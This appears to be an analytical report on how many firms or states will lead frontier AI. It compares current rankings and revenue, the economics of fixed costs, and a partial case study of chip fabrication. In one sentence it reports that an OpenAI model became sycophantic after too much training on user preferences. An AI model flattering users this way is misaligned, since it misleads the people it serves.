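# How many companies or states will lead frontier AI? Comparisons with chips, aircraft, nuclear weapons, space launch and computing

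## How many AI leaders there are now, and what past industries can say about the future number

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, read contracts and work through physics problems, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. At the end of 2026, the best-known families of such models are Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI (which also runs ChatGPT) and Gemini from Google. Other competitors include Meta (with its Muse models), SpaceX (which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models) and several Chinese companies, among them Moonshot (with Kimi).

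A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. The main reason is expense. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists three things a developer needs: data, talent and compute (the computing power for training and running models). Frontier developers will pay more than $5,000 for one decent programming exercise to train a model on, and Meta has offered top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, by Epoch AI's count, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this spending is a fixed cost, which a company pays once regardless of how many customers it gets. In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*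 (2026) described even the strongest labs as under pressure to sell shares to the public to keep going.

The number of AI leaders may affect the risk of catastrophe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a very powerful AI first, and found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely because each team is tempted to skimp on safety. A single leader would have no such race, but whoever controlled that company or state would hold a great deal of power with no rival to check it.

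### Counting the leaders in December 2026

The number of leaders today is anywhere from one to 47, depending on the yardstick.

Counts of AI leaders are low when they are based on capability rankings. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines each new model's results on a set of tests into an Intelligence Index. The top score in November was 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. On a separate Epoch AI index, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174, according to *AI*, a scoreboard for investors (Parekh, 2026).

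Arena is a website where people vote between anonymous answers from AI models. In the week of November 16, Google's models took the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2 entered at seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 warns that these votes record what users like, not what a model can do, and that gaps of a few points are effectively ties. So Arena is decent evidence about who can sell a chatbot, but weak evidence about who could build the most dangerous system.

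Different companies can lead on different tests within a single index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall. But six different models from five companies won the nine component tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was best at one set of command-line tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at one test of office automation, and Meta's Muse Wonder at a test on documents. The overall ranking therefore depends on a judgment about how much each test should count. The forecasting company FutureSearch faced a similar choice when it ranked five American labs on their models, data, compute, talent and use of AI in their own research. A plain average put Google first, but the analyst gave more weight to talent and the use of AI in research, and picked Anthropic.

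We can also measure how far behind a follower is by how long ago the best public model reached the follower's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Moonshot just misses a three-month cutoff, and Amazon just makes a six-month one. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, because a follower that releases nothing new falls a day further behind every day. Raschka compared only public models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

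The lag also depends on the skill being measured and the benchmark used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap between open and closed models at about four months in September, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the Intelligence Index, but by 12 on the October version, which relies much more on questions that developers cannot see in advance.

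Counting by revenue gives a shorter list of leaders. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two. Google bundles much of its AI into office software and cloud contracts, so outsiders can't see that revenue separately. The claim that two firms have most of the revenue therefore applies only to revenue that outsiders can see.

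Counting by compute gives five AI leaders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers what it calls the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX. In a separate estimate for the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

The broadest count includes everyone who makes a language model. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts 47 such developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over about three years, the number whose models offer the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that it has few sellers that matter. Most of the 47 are far from the top. In between, *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay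 from July, counts ten labs working "at scale": five American, four Chinese, and Mistral in France.

| Yardstick | Who qualifies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the Intelligence Index, November | Anthropic | 1 |
| Most of the visible revenue, third quarter | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Within three months of the best public model, December | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; Meta uncertain | 3 or 4 |
| Best at one or more of nine tests, October | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot | 5 |
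| Largest frontier developers by compute, September | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | 5 |
| Within six months of the best public model, December | The first three, Moonshot and Amazon; probably Meta | At least 5 |
| Best performance for some price, April | American and Chinese firms | 8 |
| Labs working at scale, July | Five American, four Chinese, one French | 10 |
| All developers of language models, April | | 47 |

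The three-month and six-month rows involve some inference. Raschka measured only open-weight models, but OpenAI and Google both score far above Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, so they are presumably less than three months behind the leader. Meta is harder to place because Arena's voters like Muse Wonder, but it scored no higher than 50 on the Intelligence Index in October, when the leader had 58 and Kimi had 46.

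One could also count countries. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) says that the United States and China "effectively have a duopoly" in leading language models. With a three-month cutoff, only the United States would count, because China's best entry misses the cutoff by a couple of days.

In this report, a **leader** is a company or state whose best work in a technology matches the best anyone can do or trails it by no more than a stated short time. For frontier AI, that limit is three months, measured on publicly available models. By this definition there were three leaders in early December 2026, all American, but Meta and Moonshot were close enough to the limit that the exact number deserves little weight. The definition is based on capability because a lab with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. It measures the gap in time because months, unlike test scores, can be compared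 across industries. The limit has to vary by technology, since three months is a long time between AI models but very little in the design of an airliner.

### A leading group that keeps changing

A snapshot of December might mislead, because the order at the top changes quickly. On October 27 Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58, while Google's best model scored 50. Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, but by November 17 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it. Over a longer period, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the fall of 2025, then Google as the leader, then Anthropic by spring, with OpenAI closing the gap again in April.

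Customer preferences also change quickly. Among companies buying AI tools for the first time, Anthropic received more than 73% of spending in March 2026, according to payments data in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had split that spending evenly, and in early December 2025 OpenAI had led 60 to 40.

Against this background, commentators kept announcing that the field had narrowed to two. They did not agree on which two.

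In April *The Two-Horse Race*, a newsletter essay, named Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders. It argued that coding models earn the most money and help to build their own successors, so whoever wins at coding wins everything, and that Google and Meta were falling behind at it. The essay mocked Meta for having released no model in over a year, but Meta launched Muse Spark that same month. In July Kan and colleagues named the same pair, arguing that Google's models did badly in real programming work and that Chinese labs had too little compute. A Taiwanese report on SemiAnalysis' work later that month, 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), ranked Google fifth, partly because it had leased up to a million of its own AI chips to Anthropic with no right to take them back.

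That was also the month in which *The Warring States Period* declared that the race was no longer between two companies. New models had put SpaceX and Meta back in contention, and the essay counted five credible American labs. Its author admitted having wrongly expected high costs to concentrate the business in a few companies, and having underestimated how willing investors would be to fund challengers. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) still referred to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", though it said competition now extended beyond the two companies.

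On November 26 Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the tie on Epoch AI's index and valuations of well over a trillion dollars each. Eight days later Pejic called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google. Pejic argues that money buys model quality, that Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, that Google has its own chips, cloud and customers, and that OpenAI, with operating losses 24 times Anthropic's in the last quarter, will find it harder to attract public investors. This argument depends little on whose model is better at the moment. An undated article from the German broadcaster DW names the other possible pair, Google and OpenAI, as the two main contenders and calls Anthropic a strong challenger.

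None of these claims is a careful forecast, and some are investment commentary that dates quickly. The July verdict on Google looked poor by November, when Google ranked third on one list and first on another. Each writer arrived at two leaders by choosing a measure (coding, benchmark scores or access to capital) on which two firms happened to stand out that month.

The membership of the leading group has been steadier than its order. MUFG reprints Arena's top five from successive Julys. OpenAI was first in 2023, Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. Large American developers took all five places in 2025 and 2026, whereas fifth place in 2023 had gone to Guanaco-33B, which researchers at the University of Washington made by adapting a Meta model. The lead keeps passing among a small group of very rich companies, so an outsider is unlikely to take it next quarter. Forecasters need to consider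 whether that group will shrink.

### Forecasting from past cases

Two years of leaderboard data are not enough to settle that question. Another approach is to count how many leaders other expensive, strategic technologies ended up with. This is a version of **reference class forecasting**, which bases a forecast on the outcomes of past cases judged similar enough to the new one (the reference class).

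The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures* (1979). They observed that forecasters attend to the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), called focusing on the details of the case the inside view and looking at similar cases the outside view. Their example was a team Kahneman had been on that was writing a school curriculum. Everyone on the team, including an expert on curricula, guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert thought that about 40% had never finished and couldn't recall any that took less than seven years, and the team ended up finishing eight years later.

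Kahneman and Tversky's procedure does not throw the inside view away. The forecaster picks a class, finds the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes before, and then pulls the estimate toward the class average accordingly:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past intuitive estimates and what actually happened. An *r* of 1 leaves the intuitive estimate unchanged, and lower values move it toward the average for past industries, which it reaches at 0. Suppose past industries averaged three leaders, a forecaster's own estimate for AI was one, and *r* was 0.25. The corrected estimate would be 3 + 0.25 × (1 − 3), or 2.5. Given how the announcements of a two-way race turned out, a low *r* seems about right for this subject.

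The method has worked best when there are many similar cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) collected cost records for 258 transport projects and found that rail projects overran their budgets by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%. Someone planning a railway can use the rail average to adjust their budget.

Those figures already depend on a choice of category, because a road tunnel can be counted as a road or as a tunnel. This is the **reference class problem**: the same case belongs to many classes, and each class has its own base rate (the share of its members with a given outcome). John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two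 rates support opposite advice about whether he should live there.

Hans Reichenbach's answer, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the patient, that would mean finding records of English people with tuberculosis. This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI because the cases that closely resemble it are too few to average. A fair number of costly technologies are of strategic interest to states, but most of them don't have a product that can be copied like a file, and of those that do, only AI may also speed up its own development. Kahneman and Tversky described a similar difficulty. They thought a class was easy to find for the sales of a new book, but hard to find for the cost of developing a new product, because past instances seem too different to compare.

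People can choose the reference class that gives the answer they already wanted. Somebody who expects two AI leaders can cite large airliners, which have two main makers, while somebody who expects the technology to spread can cite nuclear weapons, which nine states have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained about arguments of this kind in a 2010 essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He pointed out that the experiments in favour of the outside view concern tasks much like earlier tasks, such as students guessing when they will finish an assignment. When two people disagree about something new, each announces a favourite class, and neither can show that the other's is worse. Users of the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis". Daniel Kokotajlo added in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that "outside view" had come to cover many weaker methods, including plain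 reasoning by analogy, and that the name gives them undeserved credibility.

That criticism applies to any comparison between AI and a few famous industries. Seven hand-picked cases are much closer to analogy than to Flyvbjerg's 258 projects, and an average over them would mean very little. What they can offer is mechanisms. If high costs left chipmaking with few firms, one can ask whether the same forces act on AI developers, and that question has an answer that doesn't depend on which class AI "really" belongs to. It also helps to put the same questions to every case, including the ones with inconvenient answers:

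- **Who counts as a leader?** The cutoff has to be explicit, since the AI figures show how far a count can move with it.
- **What was the fixed cost?** The useful comparison is with what customers or governments were able to pay, more than with the raw sum.
- **How long did followers take?** Call this the *follow time*: how long after the first success a second, independent party matches it. "Independent" matters, because a follower that had the leader's designs shows how fast secrets travel and says less about how hard the technology is.
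- **What role did states play?** They can pay for a firm that the market would have let die, or keep a rival from buying what it needs.
- **What ended the structure, or preserved it?** An industry with two leaders for forty years and one that had two leaders for eighteen months look identical in a snapshot.

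## Why high fixed costs limit the number of firms

Economists have developed more theory about fixed costs than about the other questions. This theory shows that the number of firms a market can support depends on both fixed costs and how much customers will spend. People often argue that frontier AI must end up with one or two firms because it is very expensive, but this argument leaves out customer spending.

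### When one firm is cheapest

A **natural monopoly** is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more can. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting the output between two firms. Suppose that designing a product costs $100 million and that each unit then costs $1 to make. One firm can supply 100 million units for $200 million. Two firms that split the market evenly both pay for a design, so they spend $150 million each, or $300 million in total. The difference is always exactly one design, however many units people buy.

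High fixed costs can still leave room for more than one firm, because each factory has limited capacity. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory. But if the world wants more balls than one factory can make, a newcomer may be able to build the second factory as cheaply as the first owner could. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs but turned out not to be natural monopolies.

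Unlike a factory, a trained AI model has no fixed capacity, because its owner can run it on more chips without training it again. Vipra and Korinek (2023) pointed out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a single producer would therefore be most efficient, since training several large models to do the same tasks duplicates the cost. (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses.) This seems right, but most ordinary software meets the same condition and many software markets have several sellers, so knowing that one firm would be cheapest doesn't tell us how many can stay in business.

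### How many firms a market can pay for

The simplest answer comes from a model of free entry, which *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon 2008) sets out. Buyers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. N identical firms sell the same product, and each unit costs c to make. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the output of the others as given (Cournot competition).

If the firms produce Q units between them, the price is S/Q. A firm that makes q of those units earns (S/Q − c) × q before fixed costs. Producing more brings in more sales but lowers the price of everything it sells. Each firm expands until those two effects cancel out, and the price settles at

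p = c × N/(N − 1)

With two firms, the price is twice the unit cost. With four, it is a third above the unit cost. It follows that each firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after paying for production. Its revenue is S/N, so it earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. New firms enter as long as S/N² is more than F, and entry stops when the two are equal:

N = √(S/F)

The square root is there because an entrant does two kinds of damage to the firms already in the market: it takes some of their customers, and it lowers the margin on the customers they keep. Doubling the number of firms therefore takes four times the spending. Here are three cases with invented amounts, all per year:

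| Total spending (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Number of firms | Revenue per firm | Earned per firm before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400bn | $25bn | 4 | $100bn | $25bn |
| $400bn | $100bn | 2 | $200bn | $100bn |
| $1,600bn | $100bn | 4 | $400bn | $100bn |

If the fixed cost quadruples, the number of firms falls from four to two, but there is room for four again if the market then quadruples as well. Even if training costs are forecast to soar, predicting the number of firms also requires a forecast of revenue.

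The result also depends on how hard firms compete on price. Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, a paper about telecommunications, use a more general price formula, p = c × N/(N − φ), where a lower φ means tougher price competition. Cournot competition is the case φ = 1. Going through the same steps with their formula gives N = √(φS/F). If φ is a quarter, the $400 billion market with a $25 billion fixed cost has room for two firms instead of four. If φ is zero, any two firms will undercut each other until the price equals the unit cost. Neither can then recover F, so only one firm enters in the first place. (This is Bertrand competition.)

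So a price war among many sellers can be a sign that there will soon be fewer of them. In late 2024, the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra thought AI was close to the Bertrand case. Their paper *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) cites observers who said the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

We can apply the formula roughly to current figures. Anthropic and OpenAI took in about $27 billion between them in the third quarter of 2026. Under Cournot competition, that would support three equal firms only if each had fixed costs of $3 billion a quarter or less. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute alone in that quarter. Some of that went on serving customers, which isn't a fixed cost, and Google's AI revenue would add an unknown amount to S. Still, it's quite possible that sales can't cover the fixed costs of all the current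 leaders, and that investors are making up the difference because they expect S to grow. If investors stopped doing so, the field could shrink without any change in the technology.

### When firms choose how much to spend

The formula treats the fixed cost F as a given, like the price of a standard factory, but an AI lab can always spend more on research to get a better model. Two lines of theory about competition over quality suggest that even a huge market may have few firms.

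*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) studies products that differ in quality, meaning that everyone would choose the same one if prices were equal. It assumes that a buyer's satisfaction is the product's quality multiplied by the money the buyer has left after paying for it. Suppose that buyers' budgets are spread evenly between $100 and $150, and that two firms sell products of quality 10 and quality 8, each of which costs $5 to supply. Even if the weaker firm charges only $5, the better firm can win every customer by charging just under $24. (At $24, a buyer with $100 would be equally satisfied with either product, because 10 × (100 − 24) and 8 × (100 − 5) both equal 760.) If the better firm charged $25, it would earn slightly more per sale but lose a tenth of its customers, so its profit would fall. It therefore keeps its price just under $24, and the weaker firm can't sell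 anything at a price that covers its costs.

The outcome in that example didn't depend on fixed costs. It didn't depend on the number of buyers either, because ten times as many people with the same range of budgets would make the same choices. Shaked and Sutton prove that, under certain conditions, only a limited number of firms can have customers while charging more than their unit cost. The limit depends on buyers' tastes and on how widely their incomes vary. Once the market reaches that limit, a larger market or lower fixed costs won't make room for another firm. They call such a market a natural oligopoly.

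The condition is that all buyers would rank the products in the same order if each product sold at its unit cost. Let c(u) be the unit cost of a product of quality u. A buyer with income Y would choose an intermediate quality, neither the best nor the worst, where

Y = c(u) + u × c′(u)

and c′(u) is how fast unit cost rises with quality. If a better product costs hardly any more to supply, the right-hand side is roughly the unit cost. Every buyer who can afford the product has more than that, so they all want the best one. Shaked and Sutton expect this where quality comes mainly from research and development. If unit cost climbs steeply enough that richer and poorer buyers want different qualities, any number of firms can fit between them. The limit also disappears when buyers differ enough in what they will pay, as *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* shows. In the example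 above, if budgets ran from $100 to $300, the better firm would gain by raising its price and leaving the poorest buyers to its rival.

AI fits this theory only in part. Research accounts for much of a model's quality, but the best models usually cost more to run than small ones, and someone with an easy task may sensibly choose a small one. Buyers also disagree about which model is best. Goldstein and Salib note that one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and that some people simply prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. These differences leave room for more firms. The theory does allow for a pattern that resembles AI, in which any number of firms sell an identical, lower-quality product at cost while a few charge more for something better. Many companies can run the same open-weight model for customers, while a few labs charge extra for frontier models.

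The other line of theory treats the fixed cost as something firms choose. An **endogenous sunk cost** is an outlay that a firm can't recover and whose size it chooses, such as spending on research or advertising. In a market twice as large, the same improvement in quality wins twice as many extra sales, so every firm has a reason to spend more, and a firm that doesn't keep up loses customers. The fixed cost F therefore rises with market size S. If they rise in proportion, as in the first and third rows of the table, the market quadruples and still has four firms.

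Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through an example based on a model by the economist John Sutton. While the market is small, N = √(S/F) holds, so a larger market has more firms. Past a critical size, about 1,000 units of spending in their example, firms start to compete by raising quality. The number of firms is just over three at that point and slowly falls as the market grows further. Without competition over quality, a market of 100,000 units would have room for 31 firms at the same entry cost. Customers still gain from this competition because quality rises faster than price.

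How far the number falls depends on how hard it is to buy quality. Suppose that doubling the quality of a product multiplies the cost of developing it by about 2^γ. If the market in Ford and Stern's equation grows without limit, the number of firms approaches the solution of

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

In their example γ is 2, so doubling quality costs about four times as much, and N approaches 2.6. If γ were 10, doubling quality would cost about a thousand times as much, and N would approach 6.9. A spending race drives out more firms when extra spending raises quality a lot.

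Sutton tested the general idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), using twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Among markets with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, he found the lowest concentration in the largest markets. In markets with heavy advertising, the biggest firms kept a substantial share of sales however large the market was. His theory sets only a minimum for concentration, so a market can easily be more concentrated than that, for example after mergers.

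Sutton later extended the argument from advertising to technology in a second book, reviewed in Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000). Marín Uribe and Siotis tested it on the chemical industry in *Innovation and Market Structure* (2002) and found strong support. They identified which chemicals buyers treat as substitutes, since research on a pigment doesn't win customers from a company that makes fertiliser. By contrast, Korinek and Vipra observe that one AI model can edit text, plan holidays, check code and give health advice, so money spent improving it can win customers in many markets at once. That makes a spending race more attractive in AI than in most of the industries where economists have tested the theory.

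### Do rising training costs mean fewer AI leaders?

Vipra and Korinek originally expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra were more cautious. They argued that as the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of fixed size has room for fewer firms. But they also expected the market to grow, and said it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

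This is the same reasoning as √(S/F). They cite an estimate that compute spending on frontier training runs had been growing 3.09-fold a year. If fixed costs rose at that rate while revenue only doubled each year, a market with room for four firms would have room for two after three years. They also suggest that some companies had anticipated this. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

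Since then revenue seems to have kept up with training costs. Korinek and Vipra put the whole market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now have annualized revenue of $108 billion. That is slightly more than threefold growth a year, about the same as the training-cost trend. The number of firms near the top has changed little. Korinek and Vipra listed four leading labs in November 2024 (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic), and three of those are the leaders today. The match between revenue and cost growth may be partly luck, because the cost trend covers only final training runs, not failed attempts and other experiments. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about ninetyfold since 2023. Still, the match is a reason to doubt that rising costs alone will soon leave a single firm.

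Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, drew up general criteria for natural monopoly in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They adapted the criteria to how companies produce foundation models and applied them to the market at the time. This approach can test whether one firm could supply the market at the lowest cost under current conditions. It is less useful for predicting the number of firms, which depends on how costs and revenue change.

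Goldstein and Salib object that these studies predate both the cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a shift in how labs train their models. They also argue that training isn't expensive compared with demand. They put the training cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million and mention speculation that GPT-5 cost $1 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

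Those figures are a good argument against monopoly but a weak one against oligopoly. If we treat $13 billion as the whole market and $1 billion as the whole fixed cost, the formula gives 3.6, so there is room for three firms. This estimate is crude. Including other companies' revenue would raise it, and including research spending beyond the training run would lower it. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the leading labs' losses mostly to heavy investment in research, development and growth, which in Sutton's theory is the spending that keeps the number of firms low.

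Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that it costs little to train a model as good as the world's best six months later. They cite, among other reasons, an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. But at that rate, a follower who waits six months still pays about 60% of what the leader paid. Even if costs fell tenfold a year, the follower would pay nearly a third, which is a lot of money if the leader spent billions. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway whose track halves in price every eight months, so that a second company can soon afford to build a line. But an AI lab that has matched last year's best model has to sell it against this year's, whereas the first railway's trains don't get much faster while the second company waits.

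DeepSeek is better evidence for Goldstein and Salib. Its V3 model was much more capable than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, about a twentieth as much. GPT-4 was by then more than a year and a half old, but V3 was also only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics replied that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that OpenAI's published training costs leave out research too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million. This is a strong argument that imitation is cheap, but it doesn't show that the next frontier model will be cheap for whoever builds it first.

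They also point out that performance rises slowly with computing power, so a model that is almost as good as the best needs far less of it. In Sutton's model this would be a high γ, which allows more firms. However, γ measures what buyers will pay for, and a small lead on tests may be worth a lot commercially. For example, Anthropic won most of the spending by new business customers in March 2026, although its models were not far ahead of OpenAI's. If small leads regularly bring in that much business, labs have good reason to keep outspending one another.

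The two sides disagree less about user data than they seem to. One worry about AI monopoly is that a popular model collects more data from its users, which makes it better and therefore more popular. Goldstein and Salib answer that labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This depends much more on good problems and virtual environments to practise in than on records of users' chats. Too much training on users' preferences can also do harm, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic. Korinek and Vipra had already written that user data was not the main source of improvement. But reinforcement learning has its own fixed costs, such as the expensive programming exercises that labs buy, so the change removes one advantage of having many customers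 while raising the costs that revenue from those customers has to cover.

Goldstein and Salib concede that competing at the absolute frontier is "enormously expensive" and say that roughly four firms dominate it. Their case against monopoly concerns prices and the whole market for advanced models, including those a few months behind. They could be right even if only one firm were at the frontier. A company that is always six months behind can keep prices down, but it isn't a leader under a three-month limit.

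Cheap followers may even reduce the number of leaders by shortening the time a leader can charge extra for a better model. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year but a profit margin of only about 1%, or $100 billion, because competition keeps prices close to the cost of running the models. If that profit has to pay for research and training, all four can survive only if each needs less than $100 billion a year for them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. If that cost grew 3.09-fold a year, a single training run would cost more than $100 billion in 2029. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, since no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever, but it would have to slow considerably to support four firms with such thin margins.

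Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubt that secrecy or patents will protect the leading labs for long. They still expect concentration because, besides money, newcomers need things that established companies control, such as computing infrastructure and large amounts of private data. But Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it had a model in the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Very few people can spend that much, however, and xAI is no longer among the leaders.

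All these economic models assume that a firm with enough money can match its rivals. That assumption could fail if AI speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal AI models makes the fastest progress on the next ones, so it pulls further ahead. A rival might then be unable to catch up even in a market large enough to pay for both. Public rankings showed little sign of this in the autumn of 2026, when the lead passed from Anthropic to Google and back within a few weeks. But those rankings cover only released models, and the loop would show up first in the models that labs keep for their own use.

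## Leading-edge chip fabrication: from about two dozen firms to three

Chipmaking is a good test of this theory because its fixed costs have grown faster than its sales for decades, and there are records of which companies dropped out and when.

A fab (fabrication plant) makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines project a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, etch it in, and repeat this layer by layer until the wafer holds many copies of the finished circuit. Workers then test the wafer, cut it into chips and package them. In 2007 the whole process took 12 to 18 weeks, according to Texas Instruments' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to American regulators.

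Many chip companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, have no fab. They design chips and pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

A **process node** is a generation of manufacturing technology. Each full node shrinks lengths on the chip to about 0.7 of what they were, which is why 90 nm followed 130 nm. A transistor then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on a chip. The number in a node's name used to describe the length of a part of the transistor, but now it is just a label. *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023) notes that Intel's 10 nm node is roughly equivalent to the 7 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung.

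### Counting the makers at each node

*Technology Node*, a page on the chip reference site WikiChip, lists the companies with a fab for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at each node. The years come from the same page.

| Node | Year | Makers | Gone from the list since the previous node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 | |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 | Analog Devices, Atmel, Rohm, Sanyo, Mitsubishi, ON Semi, Hitachi, HLMC |
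| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 | Cypress, SkyWater, Sony, Infineon, Sharp, Freescale (HLMC returns) |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 14 | |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 10 | Fujitsu, Renesas, Texas Instruments, Toshiba |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 6 | Panasonic, STMicro, HLMC, SMIC |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 | IBM (SMIC returns) |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 | UMC, SMIC, GlobalFoundries |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 5 | (SMIC and GlobalFoundries return) |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 4 | GlobalFoundries |
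| 3 nm | 2022 | 3 | SMIC |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 | |

The increase at 7 nm is misleading, because GlobalFoundries cancelled its 7 nm process before making any chips for customers.

People often quote a figure of 26 makers at 130 nm. In one widely cited source, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) write that the number of companies with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16, but they use 26 in a calculation in the next paragraph. They credit the data to slides by Stacy Smith, an Intel executive, from a company event in March 2017. Feldman (2017), in *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moores Law*, described the event as an attempt to reassure investors and customers that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, still held. Intel had an interest in showing how few rivals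 could keep up, but WikiChip's list of names shows much the same decline.

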